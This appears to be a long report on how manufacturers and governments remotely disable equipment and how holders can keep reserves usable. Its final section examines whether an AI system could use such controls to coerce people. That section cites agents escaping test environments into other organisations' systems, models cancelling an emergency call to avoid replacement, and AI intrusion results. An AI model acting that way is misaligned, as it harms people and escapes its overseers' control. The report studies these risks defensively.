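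| Ventilators in US hospitals | Manufacturers | Withheld software, parts or manuals | No count | Often weeks | Manufacturers, or repairers with copied tools | A campaign group's survey and interviews |
| Iran's F-14s | The US government | Withheld parts and support | All but about a dozen of 79, gradually | Up to decades | Iran's own mechanics | Outside estimates that disagree |
| Russian airlines' fleets | Western makers and governments, for most aircraft | Withheld parts and support | 130 of 673, about 60 more than usual | Months to years | Airlines, with smuggled and salvaged parts | Fairly good: a newspaper's count |

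### Locks in the machine and locks in the network

Holders had the best chance of restoring equipment when the lock was inside a machine they physically held. Porsche owners did so in hours or days, and the researchers in Poland in months, both without the maker's help. The Russian army had no lock in its terminals to remove, because SpaceX was refusing them from its own side, and nine months later the army had only a partial substitute.

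The lock on Deye's inverters acted inside the inverter itself, on the owner's wall, but the code that lifted it was in China. Having physical possession of equipment helps keep it usable only if the holder can change the software inside it.

The controlling party can lift a network lock as quickly as it imposed it, because nobody has to visit the equipment. It can also keep changing the terms. On 14 October 2026 the speed limit on Starshield was about 160 km/h. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that it fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again. Mediasat's *Starshield works again in Ukraine, but who restricted it is unclear* (2026), however, cites a Ukrainian member of parliament who believed service was back to normal on the 15th. Most later accounts date the full restoration to 24 October. Kuragina's *Tethered to Starlink* (2026) describes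 drone units constantly testing how fast they could fly before losing the link. By contrast, a mechanic who has removed a lock from a train can see that the train runs and expect it to run again the next day.

### How many machines stop together

At most, all the machines controlled by the same party can stop, and the trigger determines whether they stop together. SpaceX disconnected most Russian terminals in one night. The Iranian jets stopped working one at a time as parts wore out, so mechanics could choose which ones to sacrifice.

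The Polish trains were an intermediate case because they had the same maker, but each one counted its own idle days. According to Newag's chronology, the railway asked for help with one train on 14 April 2022. Reports of two more followed on 27 May, two more on 2 June, and two more on 14 September. Lower Silesia therefore never lost all its Impuls trains on the same morning. But the staggered failures probably made the cause harder to see, because each one looked like a separate failed repair.

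The number of machines affected can be a poor guide to the damage. Ukraine has about 200,000 Starlink terminals. By the end of 2024, US contracts had provided for connecting only about 3,000 of them to Starshield, but those terminals guided the drones that hit Russian supply lines. Kuragina cites a count by the open-source project Oko Gora, which recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day of the October limit than the previous month's average. One day's count from one group is a rough measure, and some of the drop may have come from crews grounding their drones until they understood the problem. Still, one commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

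The Russian terminals had some protection at first because Ukrainian forces also relied on Starlink, which made a blanket blackout impossible (The Washington Times, 2026). That protection ended once Ukraine had a list of its own terminals.

Equipment from different makers may still share important parts. Newag says that other manufacturers install the same control computers, and in its chronology it mentions trains in Poland that have them, made by the Swiss company Stadler. The locks the researchers found were in Newag's program, so a Stadler train would not have them, but a fault in the computer itself could affect both makers' trains. Splitting a reserve between two brands therefore protects it only against problems the brands do not share.

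### Recognising a lock

In Poland, the first train was stuck from at least mid-April until August. Railway Supply reports that the researchers' analysis took two months, so about two months had passed before anyone looked for a lock. During that time SPS, the independent workshop, searched for a mechanical or electrical fault and asked the railway for software that it did not have. In May, Newag said that somebody had interfered with the train's software, and the dispute kept the train where it was.

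The trains' displays gave no sign of a lock, and one showed a broken compressor instead. Deye's inverters displayed a notice that they were not permitted in the country, and Russian soldiers worked out within hours that SpaceX had disconnected them. Neither the inverters' owners nor the soldiers could do much with this knowledge, since recognising a lock quickly saves a lot of time only when the holder has some way to remove it.

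### Copying a bypass from one machine to the next

Dragon Sector's work was most useful on later trains. BadCyber lists 13 broken-down Impuls trains outside Lower Silesia, from Szczecin in the north-west to Kraków in the south, and reports that the team's tool got them all running. The tool worked across different versions of the software because it changed only stored values.

The way around the Starlink block did not scale like this, because each Russian terminal needed its own registration by a willing Ukrainian.

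A holder may also have a bypass available and not use it. When two more trains failed in September 2022, Dragon Sector had already shown the railway that it could start them. According to Newag's chronology, the railway still ordered diagnostics from Newag. No reason appears in the chronology, though a public railway might well prefer the manufacturer's sign-off to a hacker's tool. Using Newag was not obviously faster. For the two trains from June, Newag sent its quotations for finished work almost four and almost ten weeks after the railway had reported the trains.

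### Parts and skills

Bloom Energy could repair 170 ventilators in a weekend because it had the manual, engineers and a working production line. Finding a bypass also takes spare hardware. The researchers in Poland damaged both of their spare control computers. According to BadCyber, one stopped responding after they loaded an older version of the software, and a capacitor in the other burned out. Without spares, they would have had to experiment on the computers in the trains when the railway was already short of trains.

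The position of the lock probably matters most, because it determines whether a holder's parts, skills and copied tools can help. The number of machines that stop together is probably second. Ten episodes are too few to prove this order, and the aircraft fit it only loosely because they had no lock.

### What a delay costs

The following calculation illustrates how these conditions combine. The numbers are invented, except for the longer search time, which comes from the case of the Polish trains. Losses are counted in unit-days, where one unit-day is one machine out of use for one day.

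Suppose that M machines lock on the first day of an emergency. Finding a bypass takes d days, and nothing works in the meantime, so the holder loses M × d unit-days. Technicians then restore r machines a day, which takes M/r days. The number still locked falls steadily from M to zero during that period, so on average half of them are out, and the holder loses another M/2 × M/r. Altogether:

**unit-days lost = M·d + M²/(2r)**

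The formula holds only if the last machine is back before the emergency ends, that is, if d + M/r is no longer than the emergency.

Suppose that a region needs 100 generators for 90 days, or 9,000 unit-days. One maker supplied 72 of the generators, and these lock on the first day, while the other 28 keep running. A bypass takes 60 days to find, and technicians can then restore two generators a day.

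During the 60-day wait, 72 × 60 = 4,320 unit-days are lost. Restoring all 72 generators would take another 36 days, until day 96, but the emergency ends on day 90. In the remaining 30 days, technicians restore 60 generators, and the number still locked falls from 72 to 12. An average of 42 are locked over that period, which adds 42 × 30 = 1,260 unit-days. The total loss is 5,580 unit-days, or 62% of what the region needed.

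If nobody had found a bypass, the loss would have been 72 × 90 = 6,480 unit-days. Two months of research and a month of repairs recovered only 900 of those because they came so late.

With a tool ready, the region might need two days to start and could then restore ten generators a day. It would lose 72 × 2 = 144 unit-days during the wait and 72²/(2 × 10), or about 259, during the restoration. The total is about 403 unit-days, or 4.5%.

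If the region had instead bought half of the 72 units from a second maker, only 36 would have locked. Without a tool, it would have lost 36 × 60 = 2,160 unit-days to the wait and 36²/(2 × 2) = 324 to the restoration, for a total of 2,484, or 28%.

The table adds two further combinations, which separate the effect of finding a bypass quickly from that of applying it quickly.

| Situation | Locked (M) | Days to a bypass (d) | Restored per day (r) | Last one back | Unit-days lost | Share of 9,000 |
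|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass found | 72 | – | – | Never | 6,480 | 72% |
| Slow search, slow repairs | 72 | 60 | 2 | After the emergency | 5,580 | 62% |
| Slow search, fast repairs | 72 | 60 | 10 | Day 67 | 4,579 | 51% |
| Second maker, slow search, slow repairs | 36 | 60 | 2 | Day 78 | 2,484 | 28% |
| Tool ready, slow repairs | 72 | 2 | 2 | Day 38 | 1,440 | 16% |
| Tool ready, fast repairs | 72 | 2 | 10 | Day 9 | 403 | 4.5% |

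In this example, finding the bypass early reduces the loss far more than adding technicians. Having five times as many technicians reduces the loss only from 62% to 51% if they must wait 60 days for the bypass, while having the tool ready reduces it to 16% with the original number of technicians. Repair speed becomes more important in a much larger reserve, because doubling the number of locked machines doubles the loss from waiting but quadruples the loss from the repair queue, since M is squared in the second part of the formula.

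A second maker keeps more generators running at the worst point, which the totals don't show. Suppose the region's hospitals and waterworks need at least 50 generators. With one maker and no tool, the region has fewer than 50 running for the first 71 days. With a tool ready, the shortage lasts about four days, which is still dangerous for a hospital. With a second maker, at least 64 generators run throughout, even though the region loses six times as many unit-days as it would with the tool.

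### What the calculation leaves out

Repeated locking is probably the most serious omission. The Starshield limit came back less than three weeks after full speed returned, and a Newag update removed a quick way of unlocking trains. Suppose the region has its tool ready, but all the generators lock again on day 45. If the tool still works, the loss doubles to about 806 unit-days, or 9%. If the second lock defeats the tool and a new bypass would take 60 days, all 72 generators are unusable for the rest of the emergency, and the loss rises to about 3,643 unit-days, or 40%.

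Getting a machine running again can also leave it without protections or updates. Many of the repaired Porsches no longer had theft protection, and a generator kept offline to avoid another lock will not receive security or bug fixes. These losses hardly matter in a 90-day emergency, but they would matter in a reserve that has to last 20 years.

The calculation also treats every machine as either working or useless, but the Starshield limit left most terminals usable and removed the function that drone crews needed. The calculation assumes that the 28 other generators start without trouble, but about one in eight ventilators in the US stockpile was out of service in March 2020 even though no lock was involved.

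The 60-day figure may be too optimistic for a first encounter with a hidden lock, because it covers only the search. The delay in Poland was about four months, counted from the railway's first request for help. With a delay that long, the region would get nothing back within 90 days and would lose the full 72%.

However, the example assumes the worst timing, with every machine locking on the first day. If machines lock at different times, as the Polish trains did, those that lock after somebody has found a bypass may be unusable for only a day or two.

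### Limits of the evidence

We know about these cases because they made the news, so they cannot show how often remote disablement happens. The press does not report on a manufacturer that unlocks a machine after one phone call, which makes the known cases look worse than average. But it also misses cases where an owner scraps a locked machine, thinking it has worn out. The Polish train case might have ended as an ordinary dispute over bad workmanship if SPS had not hired hackers.

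Much of the testimony comes from people with something to gain. The companies accused in the Newag and Deye cases deny wrongdoing, and EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek, which publicised the inverter shutdown, compete with the brand that benefited from it. Ukraine had reason to exaggerate the effect of the Starlink cutoff, and Russia to play it down. According to The Insider, Russian deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko said the cutoff had not made the drone forces less effective. By then, Russia's elite drone unit Rubikon had stopped publishing videos of deep strikes, which is better evidence than either government's statements. Admissions that hurt the speaker's own case are also useful. For example, Newag's chronology records that two trains had failed before SPS touched them.

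News reports disagreed on whether the 10,000 ventilators that President Trump said were in reserve included the 2,109 that were unavailable. The New York Times counted the 2,109 separately. CNN's *The federal government had faulty ventilators. Then the coronavirus hit* treated them as roughly 20% of the 10,000, which would leave only about 8,000 ready for use. The government's figures fit the Times's count better, since it still had about 9,400 ventilators to send out on 1 April.

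No whole national reserve stopped working at once in any of these cases. The Russian terminals come closest in scale and speed, but they were smuggled equipment in daily use, and the army still had radios and cables. The US ventilators were a national reserve, but most of them were ready to use, and the problem with the rest was neglect.

Most of the other machines were also in regular use, and stored equipment might do better or worse. A generator in a warehouse with no connection would not receive a remote command that reached every generator in the field. But it would be the first to trip an idle timer, and its owner could miss a registration deadline that owners of working machines had met months before.

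## What holders can do to keep a reserve usable

Holders can find some locks before an emergency by testing for them. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the testers wanted to know whether anyone could spy through the buses' cameras and whether the makers could affect the buses remotely.

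The cameras had no internet connection, but Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power supply control system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Yutong has this access for software updates and diagnostics, and Ruter concluded that the company could "in theory" use it to stop the bus. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since dealt with them. The VDL bus had no such link, because mechanics have to plug into it to change its software.

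News reports, such as Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese-made buses in Norway can be halted remotely, spurring increased security*, often went further than the evidence. Ruter does not describe anyone stopping a bus from outside, and ScandAsia reports that Ruter found no evidence of misuse. Ruter told Fortune (2025) that nobody can drive the buses remotely. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that Yutong had not hidden the systems well, as a company planning a secret back door presumably would. The test covered only one new bus and one older one, so it can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones of the same age.

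Yutong says that it sends updates only with the operator's approval and that they do not affect vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. This describes what Yutong does, but Ruter was asking what the connection would allow. Danish and British authorities then began looking into the same risk. Yutong also says that nobody views its data without the customer's permission, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*, but this does not show who can send a command.

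According to Bus-News, Ruter can cut a bus off immediately by removing its SIM card, but the bus then loses other connected services that it needs. Ruter, which has more than 100 Yutong buses, is instead developing firewalls and delaying signals to the buses so that staff can inspect updates before they arrive. This could stop an unexpected remote command if staff recognise it, but it does nothing about a lock already built into the bus. Ruter also expects the next generation of buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected.

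### Tests for machines in storage

A reserve needs a few more tests, because a stored machine can lock without hearing from anyone.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and run the machine offline | A check that needs a server, or a tracker that locks when it loses its signal | A check that runs only online, as Deye's apparently did | A shielded space, or removing the antennas |
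| Start it after the longest idle period expected | An idle timer, and ordinary problems such as a dead battery | A timer longer than the test | One machine out of reach for months |
| Set the clock forward in small steps | Date locks and expiring permissions | A date that falls between two steps | The test may set a lock that stays on |
| Swap a part with an identical machine | Parts pairing | Pairing of parts that nobody swapped | Workshop time, and perhaps two locked machines |
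| Connect one machine in the place where it will be used | A location check or a waiting command | Rules that the maker adds later | Possibly that machine |

Setting the clock forward in steps that are too large can miss a lock. The false compressor fault on the Polish train could appear on only 21 days a year, at the end of November and of December. A tester who tried one random date would have had about a 6% chance of finding it. Testing the first day of every month would never have found it, but testing at weekly intervals would have, because each of the two periods lasted longer than a week. Covering ten years in weekly steps takes about 520 starts, which is too many to do on a real train. A technician could automate them with a spare control computer on a bench, if the computer shows whether it is ready to run.

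Moving the clock forward by a month may also trigger an idle timer without the month's wait. This works only if the machine measures idle time by the calendar rather than, for example, by the hours it has been switched on. Setting the clock back afterwards may not unlock the machine, because it can store the lock in its memory.

A holder should risk only one machine per software version in testing, rather than the whole stock, and repeat the tests after every update. Passing every test would still not rule out disablement by remote command, because tests cannot find traces of a command that has not been sent.

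### Tools, licences and code in escrow

A holder that finds a lock before buying the equipment can bargain over it. The most useful thing to ask for is probably an offline version of the maker's own service tool, along with any unlocking codes, so that someone can deal with built-in locks and parts pairing on site. Having such a tool ready made the biggest difference in the generator example in the previous section. The contract should also include a permanent software licence, if only to prevent the argument that Newag made about the Polish railway's missing licence. These terms don't help with a lock in a network that someone else runs.

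The maker may also go out of business, and then nobody will update the tool. The usual safeguard is escrow, in which the maker deposits its source code (the form of a program that people can read and change) with an independent third party. The third party gives the code to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the maker's bankruptcy. The customer pays the third party's fees and needs programmers who can turn the code into working firmware.

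The 2024 bankruptcy of Fisker, an American electric car company, showed that having the code may not be enough. Fisker filed in June and agreed to sell its remaining Ocean SUVs to American Lease, which leases cars to rideshare drivers in New York. Davis Polk's *Fisker confirms and consummates chapter 11 plan* reports a sale of about 3,300 vehicles for up to $46.5 million, although news reports give slightly lower numbers. There was no escrow agent, but the contract offered much the same protection, with a clause quoted by InsideEVs that entitled the buyer to all the source code and existing developer work needed to operate the cars.

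However, the cars communicated with Fisker's server. On the eve of a court hearing on 9 October, American Lease learned that Fisker could not move them to a server under the buyer's control. By then American Lease had paid tens of millions of dollars, according to its court filing, quoted in Silicon UK's *Fisker Unable To Migrate EV Data To New Owner’s Server*. The cars would still have driven without the server, but The Drive's *Fisker Buyer Will Pay for Critical EV Service Data, Saving Bankruptcy Deal* explains that they would have lost remote diagnostics and software updates. A family could tolerate that for a while, but it would be awkward for a company that has to maintain 3,000 cars. The Drive attributes the problem to Fisker's lack of money, so the move may have been unaffordable rather than impossible.

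American Lease threatened to abandon the purchase (Dnistran, 2024, *Fisker Ocean Vehicle Data 'Impossible' To Port To Another Server*). Within about a week it had agreed to pay another $2.5 million for technical support, and the judge approved Fisker's liquidation plan on 16 October. The extra payment added roughly $780 a car, or 5%, to the price. It kept the service running for every Ocean owner, including people who had bought their cars earlier and paid nothing towards the support.

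The price was probably this low because American Lease could credibly threaten to walk away. It was paying for most of the liquidation plan, so Fisker's creditors needed the sale. A government that discovers the same problem ten years after filling a warehouse will have no payment left to withhold.

An escrow deposit for a reserve has to include whatever the machines need to accept a new server, such as the server software and the digital keys that machines use to recognise the server. Someone should also test the deposit by building the firmware from it and starting a machine. If the escrow agent may release the code only after a bankruptcy, the deposit is useless when a solvent company refuses to unlock equipment. It would be better to allow release when the maker fails to restore the equipment within a fixed number of hours, though the maker could still dispute the claim while the emergency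 continued.

### The Deere settlements

Individual buyers often can't get such terms, but a court or legislature can impose them. The biggest change in 2026 was John Deere's settlement with the government, filed on 8 July in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois as the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). The FTC notes that the order has the force of law only once the judge signs it, but Deere promised to comply in the meantime.

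The order requires Deere to let owners and independent mechanics disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when they diagnose, maintain or repair a machine. Deere must also let them reprogram control computers offline by 31 December 2026. Offline reprogramming matters most for a reserve, because a mechanic could do it when the phone network is down or Deere's servers are unreachable.

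The order covers only equipment in the United States, so a farmer in Ukraine gains nothing from it directly. Deere may license the tools by subscription, and the software still checks who the user is and whether that person may see the details of a particular machine. A holder's permission to use the repair tool could therefore expire while the tractor still works. Some models have engines from another company, which the order does not name, and Deere does not have to open certain repair functions for those engines until that company agrees.

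Opening the tools also leaves Deere's own access in place. An owner could clear a lock that somebody set remotely, but the order does not prevent anyone from setting another.

Prices must be "fair and reasonable", a phrase that worries repair advocates because manufacturers can interpret it loosely. The government's definition is stricter than most because the dealers' own cost is one of the factors that determine a fair price. According to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, the order is far stronger than Deere's earlier voluntary promises, which had few means of enforcement. If Deere violates the order, the government can seek to extend it. The government can also go to court over violations that happened while the order was in force, up to four years after it expires.

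Farmers' separate class action against Deere is not finished. Deere has agreed to pay $99 million, which 404 Media calculates is roughly $395 per farmer after legal fees. Critics objected to the amount and thought the settlement's repair terms were weak. Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) reports that both sides have since agreed to interpret the repair resources it covers in the same way as the government's order. That answers part of the criticism, but not the complaint about money. The deadline for objections was 4 December 2026, and the fairness hearing is on 19 January 2027.

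*John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the new repair software had only about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. Farmers may not need it every day, but anyone counting on it in an emergency should try it beforehand, preferably with the network switched off.

### Military repair and European rules

The US armed forces have similar trouble with their suppliers. In Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026), General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer, describes replacing a control panel in an amphibious armoured vehicle, which costs about $3,000. The repair takes around eight months through a contractor, but a trained Marine with an original part could do it in about four hours. Marines have also designed their own antenna mast, which they can build in ten hours for $10.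 The manufacturer's mast could cost up to $5,644 and take more than seven months to arrive.

The $10 presumably excludes the Marines' pay. Neither example involves a software lock, but both show how long a force with skilled people can wait when it has no right to the technical data.

Both chambers of Congress have put repair provisions in their versions of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, as summarised in the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*. The Senate version would give the forces more repair materials and let them hire other companies for repairs in wartime. The House version would give the government the right to use a supplier's technical data and software for its own purposes, including by sharing them with another contractor, unless the supplier showed a need for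 tighter control. Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026) notes that the House provision applies to future contracts, so equipment already in store would not benefit.

Neither provision is law. Contractors say such rules would threaten their intellectual property and discourage innovation, and they defeated a similar proposal late in 2025. According to Congresswoman Goodlander's office, the law that passed only required the Pentagon to build a system for tracking technical data. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that in November 2026 the chair of the House committee doubted that major repair reforms would survive the final negotiations this time.

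EU repair law mostly covers household goods. A directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026 forbids makers from using software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason, but only for listed products such as washing machines and phones, and the list doesn't include generators, tractors or trains. The EU's Data Act gives users access to data from their connected machines, which may help a mechanic find a fault but doesn't remove software locks.

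Lithuania has restricted remote access by law. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to 1 to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, according to LRT (2024). The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size. According to the European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese producers, the law denies companies from states on Lithuania's list of security threats the ability to remotely change a plant's power settings or switch it on or off.

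Buying and installing Chinese equipment remains legal. According to pv Europe, makers can still supply updates if a third party handles them. The law therefore targets remote commands, and it would not stop a timer already inside an inverter or a harmful update that the third party passed on without understanding it. If an inverter needed regular approval from its maker's server, cutting the connection could cause the failure that the law is meant to prevent. Home inverters, at around 6 kilowatts, are well below the law's threshold.

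Existing solar plants in Lithuania had until 1 June 2026 to comply with the cybersecurity requirements. Grid operators can now disconnect plants that missed the deadline, even if their equipment works perfectly (pv magazine, *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures*, 2026). The state wanted to prevent foreign manufacturers from denying use of the plants, but its remedy gives grid operators a new way to deny it.

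### Choosing what to store

A holder can also avoid some of these problems by splitting the stock between two makers, as in the generator example. This helps even if nobody ever discovers why one maker's machines stopped. However, the holder then needs two sets of spares and two kinds of training, and can less often use parts from one machine to repair another. Before buying, it should ask whether the two brands share control computers or a mobile network.

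Holders can avoid locks altogether by choosing simpler machines with no software or connection to lock. 404 Media reports booming demand for a new low-technology tractor, which suggests that some farmers want such machines too. But simple machines can be less efficient, and an old engine may not meet current emissions rules. Extra fuel is a minor expense for a generator that runs a few days a year, but a more significant one for a bus that runs every day. The bus operator may prefer a modern vehicle that mechanics update by cable, like Ruter's VDL, although each update then takes staff time and known security flaws stay open for longer.

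Local technicians can help with nearly every problem except a network blocking the device. They need hands-on practice, because a certificate earned five years ago on a different software version may not be much use. One medical technician reported that a manufacturer's course can cost nearly as much as the device. A region with 100 such devices could spread that cost, but a small hospital with two would do better to share a technician with its neighbours.

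Spare control computers help if a lock is stored in the computer or if technicians need something to experiment on. One is probably too few, since Dragon Sector damaged two. A blank spare may be useless without the maker's tool, so the holder should have each one programmed and paired in advance, run it in a machine for a while, and then store it disconnected. A spare running the same faulty program will have the same date lock, and someone has to update the spares when the machines change.

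### Who should hold the lock

A holder who removes remote control also loses its legitimate uses. Owners want to stop thieves, makers need to deal with dangerous faults and security holes, and governments want to keep certain equipment from hostile states. Giving the owner control of the lock would serve some of these purposes better than others.

A remote lock controlled by the owner works best against theft, because the owner usually knows first that a machine is missing and has no other reason to lock it. Bobcat already sells owners a version of this. The maker doesn't need a key, but a sealed copy should be kept somewhere in case the owner loses the original. Owners can also be careless with passwords, and an intruder in an owner's account could lock every machine at once. Requiring two people to approve any command that affects more than a few machines would reduce that risk but slow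 the response.

Preventing theft conflicts with making repair easier, because a tool that lets owners remove immobilisers would also be useful to looters. The Deere order deals with this by having the tool check its user, but that makes owners depend on somebody's permission again. Easy unlocking is probably worth the extra risk of theft for equipment in a guarded warehouse, but a hire company that leaves excavators on building sites overnight might reasonably decide otherwise.

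Safety recalls are harder to leave to owners. People who kept their Galaxy Note 7 phones despite the fire risk probably wouldn't have locked the phones themselves. Hospitals and railways are different because they have engineers and face liability if they ignore a warning. They may also know of dangers in switching equipment off that the maker does not. For example, shutting down a generator with a small fire risk during a blackout may be worse for a ward full of patients on ventilators than leaving it running. For these holders, an urgent notice and a lock they can override should achieve most of what a recall is meant to achieve.

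Equipment can receive security patches without anyone holding a lock on it, as long as there is some way to change its software. The owner can try a patch on one machine for a week and then install it on the rest in groups, so that a bad update never reaches the whole reserve at once. The other machines remain vulnerable during that week, but the greater danger is that nobody installs the patch, as happened with the supermarket freezers. Owners who take over patching from the maker have to continue it for as long as they keep the equipment.

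A lock that the owner controls is useless for export control, because the government wants to stop the owner or whoever buys the machine from the owner. Ukraine could cut off Russian Starlink terminals only because SpaceX, and not the soldiers holding them, decided which dishes could connect. Sellers of such equipment will not give up that power, and their governments may forbid them to. A buyer whose relations with the seller's government could sour should assume the lock exists and keep enough equipment without one to run its most essential services.

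## Could an AI system use these controls to coerce people?

An exporter that keeps a lock on its products has power over its buyers, and an intruder who took over its servers would have the same power. An AI system might one day be that intruder, or be running the servers already. The worry that it could use them to coerce people rests on five claims:

1. An AI system gets authority over software updates, licences or network services, either by breaking in or because people give it the work.
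2. It can then deny the use of many fleets of equipment at once.
3. The reserves that people would fall back on depend on the same services.
4. People cannot restore the equipment in time.
5. The threat of denial is therefore enough to win concessions.

No author seems to have made the whole argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push companies and states to delegate authority to AI systems, and that people will stop investing in skills that machines are about to take over. This supports the claims about authority and restoration. But the process it describes doesn't require AI systems to seize power, so its argument doesn't include coercion. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that society could reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable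 under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models the bargain between people and a far more capable AI, which is relevant to the concessions. The claims about many fleets and reserves are inferences from equipment cases such as the Russian Starlink terminals.

### Breaking in

A company can lose control of the equipment it manages. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems lost their connection to KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders had got into the network staff used to manage the service. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline, along with many elsewhere in Europe.

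Viasat found no tampering with the modems' firmware. The intruders had taken the operator's place, as Doctorow feared could happen with tractors. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* lists a newspaper report that US officials blamed the Russian military, so this was an attack by people. Via Satellite's *Three Years Post KA-SAT Attack, Viasat Exec Talks Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that Viasat confirmed another case of unauthorised access in 2025.

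By late 2026, AI systems could carry out long intrusions without human help. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrator control of the network's research section in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that people had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

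The test left out much of what protects a real company. No human defenders were watching, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

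There is less evidence about attacks on machinery. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

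An AI system that can break into other systems may never try to, though some agents have. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had left test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). However, OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

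An older Anthropic test came closer to denying someone a service. In a fictional scenario, an AI system could avoid being replaced by cancelling an emergency call for a trapped executive. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, according to Lawfare. Those models are now out of date, and cancelling a call is different from using it to bargain.

### Getting the keys

If a company had already put an AI system in charge of these controls, the AI would not have to break in. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, predicts that people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". Its example is two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that checks every recommendation, and the other follows them blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat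 human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much more often.

The example fits equipment makers less well. A tractor company gains little from sending a thousand updates a day, and a bad update could stop its customers' machines at harvest, so it makes sense to have a person approve each one. Security patches are more urgent. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and a maker with dozens of models on sale may find that hard without automation. The hacking ability of AI systems is therefore a reason to give them access to update servers.

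AISI used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems in two weeks. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many equipment makers let AI agents approve updates or manage licences.

### Rival makers and shared models

The attack on KA-SAT affected one section of one company's network. Government customers using the same satellite kept their service, as did users of Viasat's other networks. Similarly, an AI system that controlled one generator maker's servers could stop at most that maker's generators.

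A related result in Mohseni's model is that if several identical groups of people can supply something an AI needs, none of them has leverage, because the AI can buy from another group. Leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning control of something the other side cannot get elsewhere. The same reasoning should apply with the roles reversed. An AI that can stop one brand of generator would have little to bargain with if hospitals can borrow another brand.

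Rival makers may still share a weakness if they use the same AI model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that systems sharing a model can make correlated errors without coordination. Deliberate coercion would be harder, because copies of the model at ten rival companies would have to act together while working under different staff and permissions. It is unknown whether they would.

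An AI system could also coerce people by threatening to stop working, even if it controlled no equipment. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes users who would feel disabled if they lost access to their AI system. Such a threat is strong only if no comparable model is available. MIRI's essay notes that most organisations readily switch to a better AI and that AI is making switching easier, but also that the leading companies are each trying to build one system that is best at everything.

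### Machines that keep running

The attack on Viasat also cut the satellite link to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines lost only remote monitoring and control. Enercon said in a statement carried by evwind.es that they kept running in automatic mode and could regulate themselves, although Euronews' headline, *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022), suggests that they had stopped.

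The turbines kept running when they lost their connection. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of them, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). If the turbines had needed daily permission from a server to run, Europe could have lost up to 11 gigawatts of wind power for weeks.

The claim that reserves depend on the same services is therefore true for satellite terminals and machines that often check for permission online, but false for much other equipment. Losing the satellite terminals could still do disproportionate harm, because people need communications to organise everything else.

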